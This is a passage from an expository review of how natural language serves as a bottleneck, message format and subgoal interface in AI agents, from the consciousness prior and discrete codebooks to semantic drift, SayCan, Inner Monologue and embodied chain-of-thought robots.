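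Named variables are also often causes or effects. Altitude and average temperature are correlated because altitude affects temperature, but warming the air does not change the altitude. A single action usually changes few such variables directly. If somebody locks some doors in a labyrinth, one sentence can describe what happened, even though the best route may now be completely different. Goyal and Bengio take people's ability to explain most changes in a sentence as a strong clue that changes are local when a learner describes them with the right variables.

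They conclude that a learner biased towards such variables should generalise better to new situations, because when something changes, the learner can revise one or two pieces of knowledge and keep the rest. They offer this largely as a research programme, and say it is still an open question how to implement the biases efficiently and combine them in one system.

### Where the utterance comes in

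Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, had already put part of the idea into equations. "Prior" is another word for a built-in preference. At each time t the agent observes sₜ, and three networks compute

hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

uₜ = U(cₜ, uₜ₋₁)

The full state, hₜ, is a very long vector that summarises what the agent currently represents about its surroundings. The conscious state, cₜ, is a much shorter vector made from the few elements of hₜ that an attention mechanism selects. The term zₜ is random noise, which lets the agent attend to different things and so explore different interpretations or plans. The utterance, uₜ, is a sentence that expresses the conscious state.

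A fourth network, the verifier V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ), checks whether an earlier thought is consistent with the present state. An agent watching an unstable pile of blocks may only need to predict that "the pile will fall off the table." This is far easier than predicting the next images pixel by pixel, which would require predicting where each block will land, something even people find very difficult. Training on predictions like the one about the pile encourages hₜ to contain variables that can be used to make short, accurate statements. This training can't also teach the agent what to attend to, because an agent rewarded only for correct predictions would pick trivial ones. Bengio suggests using the agent's ordinary reward to teach attention, but leaves the choice open.

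In these equations, the utterance depends on the conscious state, but the next conscious state does not depend on the utterance. Deleting U would not change the agent's thinking, so cₜ is the intermediate code and uₜ is a report of it. An agent could hear itself speak, which would make its utterance part of the next observation, but the theory does not rely on this.

Language can still affect the agent from outside. A teacher's sentence can evoke a conscious state in the agent. Because sentences name only a few concepts at once, training the agent to match its conscious states to sentences should push its variables towards ones that words can express. Bengio thinks language may help people form sharper representations in this way. This is a version of the training-signal claim.

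### Nameable is weaker than verbal

Goyal and Bengio use "generally verbalizable" to mean only that the variables can be named, not that people reason in sentences. They call the mapping from the workspace to language lossy because a sentence may leave out the thinker's uncertainty or the exact value of a continuous quantity, and Bengio adds visual imagery as another example. They also describe words as mostly pointers to nonverbal knowledge. Someone who rides a bicycle can name the skill and reason about when to use it without being able to explain how they keep their balance. They think this kind of reasoning is older than language, which implies that it doesn't need words.

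They also accept that people can name low-level things, such as an oddly coloured pixel or an L-shaped edge. Having a name is therefore not enough to make a variable useful. Variables are useful because of their sparse dependencies and causal roles, and having a name is at best a sign of these properties.

If reasoning takes place in sentences, as the stronger claim holds, an agent without language lacks something essential. Under the weaker claim, the benefit comes from selecting a few good variables, so a wordless agent that selects them should also generalise better. Bengio recommended that the first experiments use no linguistic input, so that researchers could credit any success to the training method alone.

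### Planning through a bottleneck without words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind. It has to cross an 8×8 grid to a goal square without stepping on lava, and the layout changes every episode. The agent represents the grid as a set of 64 vectors, one for each cell. Before it moves, it tries out up to five imagined steps, using a learned model of how the grid changes. For each one, it does the following:

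1. It takes a possible action and scores every cell for its relevance to that action.
2. It keeps the cells with the highest scores and gives all the others a weight of zero. The main version has a bottleneck of eight.
3. It predicts how the selected contents will change, whether there will be a reward, and whether the episode will end.
4. It writes the predicted changes back into the full set of 64 vectors.

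When a trained agent considered a step forward, for example, it attended to the lava cell in front of it.

Zhao and colleagues compared this agent with one whose model processed all 64 cells at every imagined step, and trained each kind 20 times. During training, the agent started on the left or right edge with the goal on the opposite side, and the lava density parameter was 0.35. The two agents did equally well on new grids of the same kind, but the agent with the bottleneck did clearly better on test grids that were rotated 90 degrees and had lava settings from 0.25 to 0.55. At the 0.35 setting, bottleneck sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 all beat having no bottleneck, and 4 and 8 worked best. The advantage held when the cells changed colour at random as a distraction, and in a task where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a chest, so that the result of stepping onto the chest depended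 on another object elsewhere in the grid.

Goyal and Bengio's argument predicts this result, and the agent used no words. But the experiment tests only part of the argument. The environment supplied the grid already divided into cells, with a code for what each one contained, so the agent didn't have to discover its variables. Some of those variables, such as "lava" and "goal", were also easy to name. The bottleneck applies to each imagined change rather than to the whole decision, because the agent uses all 64 cells to estimate the value of an imagined position. The result is therefore better evidence that a change depends on few things than that all information for a decision should pass through one small store.

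Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports a failed earlier design in which each cell was either fully selected or not selected at all. To learn how the grid worked, the agent had to pick the right cells often, which it couldn't do until it knew how the grid worked. Giving the selected cells graded weights solved the problem, because training could then improve the selection and the predictions together. Choosing a word is also an all-or-nothing decision, so an agent that had to invent a vocabulary while learning a task might have the same difficulty.

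Zhao notes that the grids were small and deterministic, and that their rules stayed the same between training and testing. The agent also planned one move at a time, so its errors accumulated as it looked further ahead. A later system, Skipper, plans over intermediate checkpoints instead, also without using sentences.

### Discrete messages without a vocabulary

Words are discrete as well as few. Two people may have met very different cats, but both use the word "cat", and neither has to reproduce the other's mental picture. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb et al., 2021) gives this as its motivation for having the parts of a neural network communicate in a limited set of symbols.

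The symbols are vectors e₁ to e_L in a codebook that all parts of the network share and that training adjusts along with everything else. To send a message, the network cuts its vector into G segments s₁ to s_G and replaces each with the nearest entry in the codebook:

oᵢ = argmin over j of ‖sᵢ − eⱼ‖

The receiver gets the chosen entries joined end to end. Rounding usually removes small differences between two senders' vectors, much as the word "cat" leaves out the differences between people's ideas of a cat. The code can still express a great deal because the symbols combine. If each of 15 segments can be any of 30 symbols, there are about 10²² possible messages.

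Liu and colleagues prove bounds on how far performance on n training examples can differ from performance in general. For discrete messages, the bound's main term is G ln L, which is about 51 in this example. For continuous messages of m numbers, it is m ln(4√(nm)), which is over 700,000 when m is 100,000, and there is a further term for noise. These are upper limits, so real discrete and continuous systems may differ much less than their bounds do.

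In one experiment, a network answered questions about pictures of coloured shapes. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Objects in the question | Continuous messages | Discrete, 1 segment | Discrete, 8 segments | Discrete, 16 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97.75 | 98.50 | 98.75 | 98.00 |
| Two | 76.00 | 80.50 | 88.00 | 84.00 |
| Three | 57.25 | 58.50 | 62.67 | 61.33 |

The gains were largest on questions that require the network to combine information about several objects. Single-segment messages helped less, and their results varied widely between runs, so the ability to combine symbols seems to matter.

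Other experiments tested generalisation. Networks that had learned to predict the movements of five objects did better with two or three objects if their messages were discrete. Discrete messages also gave a higher average score in all eight Atari games tested, but the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five (Liu and colleagues count six). In Boxing, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

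On a task of adding numbers, using the codebook to round the inputs or the updates to internal memory helped a little, while using it to round the messages between modules helped much more. This supports the idea that discreteness is particularly good for communication. However, Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which communication is important and a discrete message can carry the relevant information. They acknowledge that rounding can make a network less expressive, so the method could hurt performance where fine gradations matter.

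### Modules that exchange text

The codebook works only because all the modules train together. *Socratic Models* (2022) describes systems that avoid this by connecting existing vision, language and audio models through text, with no further training. A vision model might describe a photograph as a kitchen with a kettle and a mug, and a language model could then use that description to answer a question about what someone is about to do. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* writes this exchange as a sequence of additions to a string:

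Q → Q O → Q O A

Here Q is the question, O is the vision model's observation, and A is the language model's answer. Each model reads all the text so far and adds to it.

This approach raised a standard measure of agreement with human captions from 11.3 to 38.9 on a test of writing captions suited to their context. It also raised the share of correct first choices from 40.7% to 44.7% on a test of matching videos to text. The results show that text works as a message format between models that have never trained together, but not that it is the best format.

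*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* applies the idea to a whole agent in a framework called CoALA. It models the agent on a production system, a set of rules of the form XYZ → XWZ that replace one string with another. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon extended such rules to conditions and actions. In their thermostat example, one rule turns on the furnace if it is off and the temperature is below 70 degrees. The Soar architecture keeps perceptions, goals and intermediate results in a working memory and repeatedly applies the rule that matches them best. This working memory resembles a global workspace, but Soar's designers didn't have to make its capacity as small as that of conscious thought.

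Such systems became less popular, partly because they needed many hand-written rules and could handle only what their logical vocabulary could describe. A language model removes both restrictions. It is like a production system that has learned from text which additions to a string are likely, and its working memory can contain "the furnace smells odd" even if no programmer has defined a symbol for odd smells. The disadvantage is that a person can read a production rule but not the billions of weights that replace it, even though the messages they produce are readable.

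CoALA also gives the agent a long-term memory, with separate stores for experiences, facts and procedures. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that the framework doesn't have separate rules for updating experiences and facts. A fact about how well a training method works should stay until better evidence replaces it, while a note that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. Both are easy to store as text, but the format doesn't indicate how long to keep them, so designers still have to decide how to handle each kind of content.

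Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are close to meeting global workspace theory's conditions for consciousness. In their version of the theory, a conscious system has modules that work in parallel. The modules' outputs compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the workspace's current contents influence which outputs get in. The workspace holds these outputs, processes them to make them more coherent, and broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

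Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a set of simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a virtual town called Smallville. Each character stores its observations, beliefs and plans as sentences in one long memory file, and a retrieval function picks entries by importance, recency and relevance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't think these characters meet the conditions, because everything enters the memory file without competition and it is unclear whether there are separate modules. They propose dividing the file among a perception module, a belief module and a module for desires and plans. A function would then select the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-ranked beliefs, desires and plans as candidates for a central workspace. The language model would not need retraining. They conclude that this agent would be conscious, in the sense of having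 experiences, if the theory is correct.

Several objections question whether meeting the conditions is enough for consciousness. A network of about ten neurons could arguably meet them, and it is hard to believe that such a network is conscious. A theory that explains which information is conscious within a person may also not explain which systems are conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to both points, but ask what further condition would exclude language agents. They believe that requiring the ability to think or act, for instance, would rule out the tiny network but not the agents. Another objection is that an agent in Smallville perceives only text, and they reply that existing models can also process images.

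They also reject the requirement that the workspace be small. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of far more, not unconscious. That may be right about consciousness, but Goyal and Bengio's argument about learning depends on a small workspace, and fifty entries are much more than one sentence. If the language model's weights stay fixed, the bottleneck also cannot make it learn better variables. The proposed agent could therefore satisfy workspace theory without generalising any better. Text makes the agent easy to build, but modules that exchanged vectors could also meet the theory's conditions.

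### What text adds to a narrow, discrete code

The planning agent's advantage came from narrowness, and the shared codebook also made the code discrete, so neither benefit is evidence for English in particular. Unlike both codes, English has meanings that are established before the modules are connected. A module added to Liu and colleagues' network would have to learn how the other modules use each codebook entry, but a fire detector that writes "there is a fire" can work with any model that reads English. Goyal and Bengio wanted a common code because it would make modules interchangeable, and *Socratic Models* is the clearest example here of text making separately trained systems interchangeable.

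English also allows new concepts. A codebook has a fixed number of entries, which combine freely, but what a combination means depends on what the network has learned. When people can't explain a change with existing words, they sometimes coin a new word, and others can use it as soon as they hear a definition. Goyal and Bengio point out that someone can follow a new rule after hearing it once, though slowly and awkwardly at first. A language model also has an advantage in reading English because it has already learned from other texts what usually follows from a fire.

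None of these experiments measures how much this helps, because none compares English with a learned code between the same modules. A learned code might work better when the receiver needs details that nothing prompted the sender to include. If the vision model writes "a kitchen with a stove" and leaves out a small flame, the language model can't recover the flame from the sentence. Giving the language model the image as well would help, but then the text would no longer be a bottleneck.

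## Written subgoals between a planner and a controller

Agents can use text for instructions as well as observations. In a two-level agent, an instructor looks at the current state and writes a short instruction, such as "build a barracks", and an executor turns it into actions. Some time later the instructor looks again and either writes a new instruction or keeps the old one. In symbols, the instructor draws a message m from a distribution I(m | o), where o is the observation, and the executor draws an action a from E(a | m, o). Because the executor also sees o, the instructor only has to state what to do, not describe the scene. An omission therefore does less harm here than when a language model has only a caption. The treasure agent of Andreas and colleagues had the same kind of executor, but it used one sentence for a whole task, while these agents may write a dozen or more.

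Two-level agents existed before planners wrote subgoals in language, and their designers often struggled to choose a code for passing orders between the levels. One option is to number the skills. In a game with seven kinds of unit, each able to attack any of the seven, that takes 49 numbers, and practising skill 12 doesn't help the executor with skill 13. About ten words cover the same orders, and an executor that has learned "archer" and "dragon" separately may be able to carry out an order that pairs them for the first time. Another option is to specify a goal state, such as a picture of how a table should look at the end, but a picture also fixes details that don't matter. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many arrangements satisfy "red ball in front of blue cube", and any of them is acceptable.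 Words also make data easier to collect, because people can tell each other what to do in a game without first learning a notation.

### Instructors and executors before large language models

Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, collected such data with a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other. Each kind of unit is strong against some kinds and weak against others. Two people played as a team against a computer opponent. One typed orders but could not control the units, and the other controlled the units and was supposed to follow the orders rather than try to win. The 5,392 games produced about 76,000 instructions, two thirds of them unique. Each instruction led to about seven actions. Hu and colleagues then trained one network to imitate each role.

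Their instructor network chooses from the 500 most common instructions. The executor picks an action for every unit and takes the last five instructions into account, because a unit sent to scout should keep scouting when the next order concerns something else. (With only the latest instruction, the win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%.) The table shows results against an agent that imitated the players' actions without any instructions:

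| What the executor receives | Wins, % | Losses, % |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 41.2 | 40.7 |
| A separate code for each instruction | 49.6 | 37.9 |
| The words, without their order | 54.2 | 33.9 |
| The words in order | 57.9 | 30.5 |

The agent in the first row learned from the same games but never saw the players' orders, so the improvement in the second row may come from extra information about what the players intended. The later improvements are better evidence that words help, although the separate codes also lose some information by treating all rare instructions as "unknown". Words had a larger advantage when the list of instructions was longer. When the list grew from 250 to 500, an instructor that read the instructions word by word improved from 55.4% to 57.9%, while one that gave each instruction its own code fell from 49.7% to 43.1%.

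Jiang and colleagues trained their executor by trial and error in a simulation where an agent pushes coloured objects around. The agent earns a reward when its instruction becomes true of the scene. This rarely happens by chance, so they relabelled failed attempts as successes at other instructions. For example, if the agent is told to put a red ball behind a blue cube but pushes a green ball there instead, a program lists statements that are true of the new scene, and the agent stores the attempt as a success at one of them.

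The paper compared sentences with two other codes for the same instructions. The first gave each instruction its own separate code. It worked as well as sentences, or better, when there were few instructions, but did much worse as the list grew, even when the additions were only paraphrases. The second was a vector from which a network could reconstruct the sentence perfectly. The executor learned far less from this vector than from the sentence, although both contained the same information. The table gives the average number of instructions completed in 100 moves. In the harder test, "red" appeared in the first half of every test instruction but had never appeared in the first half of a training instruction.

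| Code | New instructions, random split | New position for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.5 | 8.1 |
| Vector with the same content | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Random actions | 0.2 | 0.2 |

So the form of the code matters as well as its content. However, the sentences came from templates, and a notation such as behind(red ball, blue cube) would also have parts that combine. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a notation, so their result suggests that codes with reusable parts work better than codes without them, but not that English works better than every other code.

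In the full system, an instructor chose one of 80 instructions every five moves. The system's tasks included arranging objects to satisfy ten spatial relations, with no reward until all ten held at once. The system learned all three main tasks, a single-level learner learned two, and two hierarchical methods without language learned none. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of language, because only the language agent could learn from the program that described each scene.

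Hu and colleagues needed tens of thousands of human instructions, and Jiang and colleagues needed that program. Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, tried to manage with much less. They used ALFRED, a set of simulated households in which an agent sees through a forward-facing camera and has to do things like heat an apple and slice it. Of about 21,000 training demonstrations, only 2,000 came with written subtasks, and even those didn't mark where in the demonstration each subtask began. The method repeats three steps:

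1. Divide each demonstration into segments, one for each sentence.
2. Have a network guess a sentence for every segment in the demonstrations that lack text.
3. Retrain the instructor, the executor and the guessing network on the result.

The first step looks hard, because a long demonstration can be cut in an enormous number of ways. But the subtasks occur in order, so the best division of the first i actions among the first j sentences follows from shorter divisions:

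score(i, j) = max over k < i of [ score(k, j − 1) + log P(actions k+1 to i | sentence j) ]

The executor supplies the probability P. If it has partly learned to follow "pick up the knife", it assigns higher probability to the actions that pick up a knife, and the cut moves closer to the right place.

With a tenth of the annotations, the executor reproduced the exact actions in 56% of subtasks, against 58% with all of them. The unlabelled demonstrations contributed little, since training on the 2,000 annotated ones alone gave 52%. Pretraining the language model on a large amount of ordinary text helped more, since the score was 49% without it. Sharma and colleagues think this pretraining provides some information about the structure of plans, for instance that slicing a tomato requires finding a knife first.

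The agent completed 0.0% of whole tasks. The demonstrations never showed it searching a house, so it couldn't find the objects it needed. Sharma and colleagues had started every search subtask with "Find", which let them send those sentences to a separate navigation module without changing the rest of the system. Success rose to 16.1%, or 40.4% with a planner that knew the layout of the house. Engineers can easily replace one part of such an agent because the interface between its parts is readable.

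These experiments don't show how much written subtasks add once an agent has put the overall task into words. *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language* (Weir, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) measured the two effects separately. An agent watches one demonstration of a task in a small grid world, such as building a house on a field, and must repeat the task on a new map. An agent that encoded the demonstration as vectors succeeded 25.2% of the time. One that first wrote a description of the task reached 65.1%, and one that also wrote subtasks reached 68.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from describing the task. Writing subtasks raised the success rate from 54% to 63% when the agent had to build on a particular terrain, but lowered it from 61% to 38% when the agent had to cover all of a terrain, where the number of repetitions depends on the map.

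Weir and colleagues also tested agents on new combinations of things they had learned to build. For example, an agent that had learned to build a pig barn and an iron shrine had to build a pig shrine. The agents with language almost always failed these tests. Even when given the correct instructions, the executor completed only 16% of these tasks, compared with 97% of ordinary ones. A network can recombine the parts of written instructions, but it may not learn to do so.

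### Semantic drift

Hu and colleagues trained their networks to copy people, which limits how well the networks can play. Rewarding both networks for winning removes that limit, but the reward doesn't depend on words keeping their usual meanings, so the meanings can change. This is called semantic drift. For example, if the instructor asks for swordsmen whenever spearmen would be useful, and the executor has learned to respond with spearmen, the pair wins just as often as a pair that uses plain English.

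Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analysed it in a very small game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor pushes a button, and both get a reward for red after a triangle or blue after a square. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the message that names the correct button, and q the probability that the executor does what the message literally says. Then

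chance of reward = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The second term appears because two errors cancel. If both agents learn by small steps that increase this chance, p changes at a rate proportional to q − ½, and q changes at a rate proportional to p − ½. Adding the rates shows that p + q moves away from 1 exponentially, and subtracting them shows that p and q move closer together. Both probabilities therefore end at 1 if p + q starts above 1, and at 0 if it starts below 1.

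An executor that starts with a good grasp of English can still lose it. Suppose the executor obeys with probability q = 0.7 and the instructor is right with probability p = 0.2. The instructor starts to improve because the executor mostly obeys. But q falls faster than p rises, because the instructor is usually wrong and doing the opposite is rewarded more often. When p has reached only about 0.28, q drops below ½, and both then fall toward 0. By the end, the instructor reliably says "push red" when blue is correct, and the executor pushes blue. The chance of reward rises steadily from 38% to 100% throughout, so a researcher who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

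A second game reverses the colours, so that a triangle calls for blue. Each game has its own instructor, but they share one executor. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the first and second instructors say "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The executor's q now changes in proportion to p₁ − p₂. If both instructors start at 0.2, the two games' effects on q cancel exactly. If the executor reversed the words, it would make up for the first instructor's mistakes but spoil the second game, where the same habit is correct. While q stays at 0.7, the first instructor learns to say "push red" for triangles more often and the second learns to say it less often, so p₁ − p₂ becomes positive and q rises to 1.

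Jacob and colleagues prove that drift cannot occur in this setting as long as q starts above ½ and the two instructors start out identical. The proof covers agents with a single adjustable number each and two games that are exact opposites, so it explains a mechanism but guarantees nothing about large networks. The team tested large networks on the strategy game, creating variants by changing the units' relative strengths. One executor trained on the original game with its own instructor, and another trained on three variants with a separate instructor for each. The imitation-trained pair won 30.3% of games against a pool of programmed opponents under the original rules. Reinforcement learning on one game raised this to 65.7%, and on three games to 76.5%.

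To measure drift, they paired the trained executors with instructors that had never trained alongside them. An executor with a private vocabulary should do badly with a stranger. Each row of the table is a different instructor, playing under the rules it knows:

| Instructor's training | Executor from one game, win % | Same, with three times the training | Executor from three games |
|---|---|---|---|
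| Imitation of people, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The executor trained on three games has a win rate 12 to 15 points higher than the one in the first column, but it had also played three times as many games in total. Against the middle column, where the totals are equal, its lead is between 1.5 and about 4 points. Win rate also depends on skill, not just vocabulary, so Jacob and colleagues tested vocabulary more directly by ordering the executors to train particular units and recording what they produced. Summed over the unit names, the probability of producing the wrong unit was 2.98 after training on one game and 1.98 after training on three, so training on several tasks reduced drift but did not stop it. The drift followed the incentives. "Swordsman" was one of the words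 that shifted most, and because spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, an executor that trained them when told to train swordsmen was more likely to win.

### A language model chooses the next step

Another way to prevent this kind of drift is to keep the instructor fixed. A large language model already associates words with their ordinary uses, and if its weights don't change, it can't develop a private code with the executor. It has also learned a great deal about everyday tasks from text, but not what a particular robot can do. When asked for help with a spilled drink, it may reasonably suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has never used one.

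Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with a system called SayCan. The robot had a set of trained skills for an office kitchen, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan doesn't let the language model write freely. It asks how probable the model considers each label as the next step of the plan, and multiplies this by an estimate of whether the skill would succeed at that moment:

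score = P(label | request and steps so far) × P(success | current state, skill)

The second factor is a value function from reinforcement learning, which predicts the future reward from a given state. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this prediction is the probability of success. Multiplying the two factors makes sense if a skill contributes only when it succeeds and was the right one to use.

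Here is one step with invented numbers. Somebody has spilled a drink, and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | Useful according to the language model | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

"Pick up the sponge" gets the highest score from the language model and "go to the table" gets the highest from the value function, but "find a sponge" has the highest combined score. The robot finds a sponge, and SayCan adds "find a sponge" to the text of the plan and recalculates the scores. With a sponge now in front of the camera, the chance of picking it up might be 0.85, which gives that skill the highest combined score. The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

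On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, people judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the requests. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the language model chose a correct plan for only 67% of requests. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on requests where the right next step depended on the starting situation, such as whether the robot was already holding the can. Ahn and colleagues also removed the language model and gave each whole request straight to the controller, which completed none of them. That result is weak evidence about planning in words, because the controller had trained only on short commands, not on requests like "I spilled my coke."

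About two thirds of SayCan's mistakes came from the language model. It often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also handled negation badly, as in requests for a snack that wasn't an apple. Letting it write a sentence of explanation before scoring the skills helped with such requests.

### Results come back as text

SayCan estimates each skill's chance of success before running it but doesn't check the outcome. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the plan still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and the language model goes on to the next one. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) fixed this by adding feedback to the same text as the plan. After each action, a success detector adds a line recording whether it worked. An object recogniser can add a list of visible objects, and the language model can also write a question for a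 person to answer. As in *Socratic Models*, the language model needs no further training.

The kitchen robot made 120 attempts in all, some of them with a person interfering so that a skill failed:

| Task | SayCan, % | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 50.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Moving objects, with interference | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
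| Driving and moving objects | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Driving and moving objects, with interference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Drawers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| All attempts | 30.8 | 48.7 | 60.4 |

Each row rests on few attempts, but the pattern fits the explanation that feedback matters most when something goes wrong. A separate robot arm that stacked blocks and sorted food showed the same pattern. It succeeded 20% of the time with a single look at the start and 90% of the time with both kinds of feedback after every step.

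Some recoveries went beyond retrying. When a person told the system that a purple block was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. People could also change the goal halfway through, or give a new instruction in Chinese. As with the furnace that smells odd, no programmer had to define a symbol for these events beforehand. However, the reports have to be right. In the kitchen, people supplied the object lists, so the 60.4% doesn't show how well the system would work with its own vision. A false report of success from the success detector misleads the planner, and a false report of failure makes the robot repeat a finished step.

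### Written subtasks in newer robots

SayCan's planner had to choose subgoals from a list because its controller could perform only those skills. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model as the controller, which maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. The instruction can be any phrase, so the planner can write subgoals freely, although the controller won't carry them all out equally well.

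In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence built such a system, called Hi Robot. A vision-language model reads the camera images and the user's request and writes a short command, which a vision-language-action model carries out. The robot cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries, and users could correct it as it worked. It followed requests better than a controller that received them directly, and better than the same controller with the general-purpose model GPT-4o writing the commands. A planner therefore seems to benefit from training on what the robot sees and does, and not just from fluency in language. The company's π0.5 model, from the same year, uses a single network to write the subtask and produce the movements. A version of π0.5 that was trained to predict subtasks but didn't write them while working ranked second to the full system, so part of the benefit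 may come from training on the subtask labels.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, returned to using two models. One reasons about the scene, can look things up on the web (local recycling rules, for instance), and passes each step in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model. Hu and colleagues divided the work the same way, but here both parts are built on broadly trained models.

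Other systems use English only at the upper level. *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot whose first planner, given the request "put all the clothes from the floor into the drawer", queries the robot's map or camera for clothes and then writes one subtask for each garment. A second language model translates each subtask into calls such as pick_up('shirt', 'floor'). English suits the first stage because people's requests are ambiguous, while the second needs a fixed call format because the controller accepts "move_to" but not "go_to". Dividing the work also makes it possible to use language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which are small enough to run on the robot itself. SayCan used a model with 540 billion parameters and had to score every skill at every step.

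### Subgoals the controller cannot carry out

A planner can write clear instructions that are impossible to carry out. In Hu and colleagues' system, the instructor sometimes ordered an attack with units it didn't have, and the executor then played weakly. Sharma and colleagues gave their instructor goals unlike any in its training. When told to clean a bowl and then slice it, it produced a tidy plan that ended with slicing the bowl with a knife. For "roll an apple", it invented an object called "the roll" and planned to roll the apple on it. In the Hi Robot comparison, GPT-4o wrote a command to pick up a "bermuda triangle".

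Such sentences are grammatical and often resemble sensible ones. A language model picks steps that usually go together in text, and as Korchemnyi and colleagues note, a plan that is plausible in general may fail in the robot's actual room. Nothing in the interface distinguishes "slice the bowl" from "slice the tomato". A numbered list of skills would rule out "slice the bowl", but also any useful request that nobody had thought of.

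SayCan gets part of this protection by combining a fixed list with estimates of success, but wrong estimates accounted for about a third of its errors. Feedback can reveal an impossible step after the robot has tried it, but this only helps if the planner uses that feedback. Huang and colleagues found that the language model sometimes named objects that weren't on the accurate list it had of those present.

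A subgoal may also be possible but beyond the controller's skill. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer tasks to SayCan, all 21 plans were correct, but only a third of them worked. The robot kept failing at the movements, which better-written subgoals would not have fixed. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, current demonstrations still mostly involve limited sets of tasks and skills, short deployments or controlled surroundings.

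## What the text contributes in robots that reason before acting

In SayCan and Hi Robot, one model writes a subgoal and another carries it out. A single vision-language-action model can do both jobs by writing some text, keeping it in its input, and then producing a movement. The purpose of this text, called a chain of thought, is less obvious than that of a subgoal, because only the model that wrote it needs to read it, and that model has already seen the same camera image.

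Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the approach its name. They started from OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters that writes seven tokens per step, all of which encode the movement itself. They trained it to write the following first:

1. the task in other words
2. a plan, as a list of subtasks
3. the subtask to do now, with a short reason
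4. a movement phrase, such as "move left"
5. the position of the gripper in the image, in pixels
6. the name of each object and the corners of a box around it

Writing out the reasoning before acting raises the number of tokens per step from 7 to 350. Other models produced the training texts from an existing collection of robot recordings with more than 2.5 million steps. An object detector supplied the bounding boxes, a program turned the robot's recorded motion into one of 729 movement phrases, and Google's Gemini wrote the plans and reasons.

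Zawalski and colleagues compared the result with OpenVLA trained on the same recordings without the text, and with a version that wrote only about subtasks. A real robot arm made 314 attempts with each, some with a new camera position, on tasks that included unfamiliar objects and instructions:

| Text before the movement | Success with familiar camera view, % | Success with new camera view, % |
|---|---|---|
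| None | 44 | 30 |
| Subtasks only | 48 | 48 |
| All six parts | 66 | 64 |

Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so with the familiar view the subtasks alone may have contributed nothing. The rest of the gain came with the movement phrases and coordinates. For example, the robot succeeded 25% of the time at putting "the edible object" in a bowl, both without text and with subtasks only, but 88% of the time with all six parts. These figures come from a handful of attempts, and the full text lowered success from 80% to 30% on one task, putting a mushroom in a tall cup. Pixel coordinates are text but hardly ordinary English, so the experiment is better evidence for writing things down before acting than for writing them in sentences.

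Writing the text also slows decision-making. On the same computer, a model that writes it makes 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second, while one that doesn't makes three or four.

### Target, memory and input

*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of such text. During training, it is a prediction target, and a network that learns to predict "the stove is off" has to form internal vectors that contain this fact. On long tasks, it can be a memory, because later decisions can use what the robot wrote earlier. When the robot acts, the text is an input to its next movement, and only this use requires the robot to wait for the text.

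The first role matches the claim that language is a good training signal, and the second matches the claim that it is a good store. The third is close to the bottleneck claim, except that the robot's movement can also depend directly on the image.

Comparing a robot that writes with one that has never seen the texts can't separate these roles, because the two robots differ in every role. Switching off the writing in a robot that learned to rely on it is also an unfair test, and Physical Intelligence's comparison of π0.5 with and without written subtasks has this weakness. Lu and colleagues therefore trained separate models that differ as little as possible.

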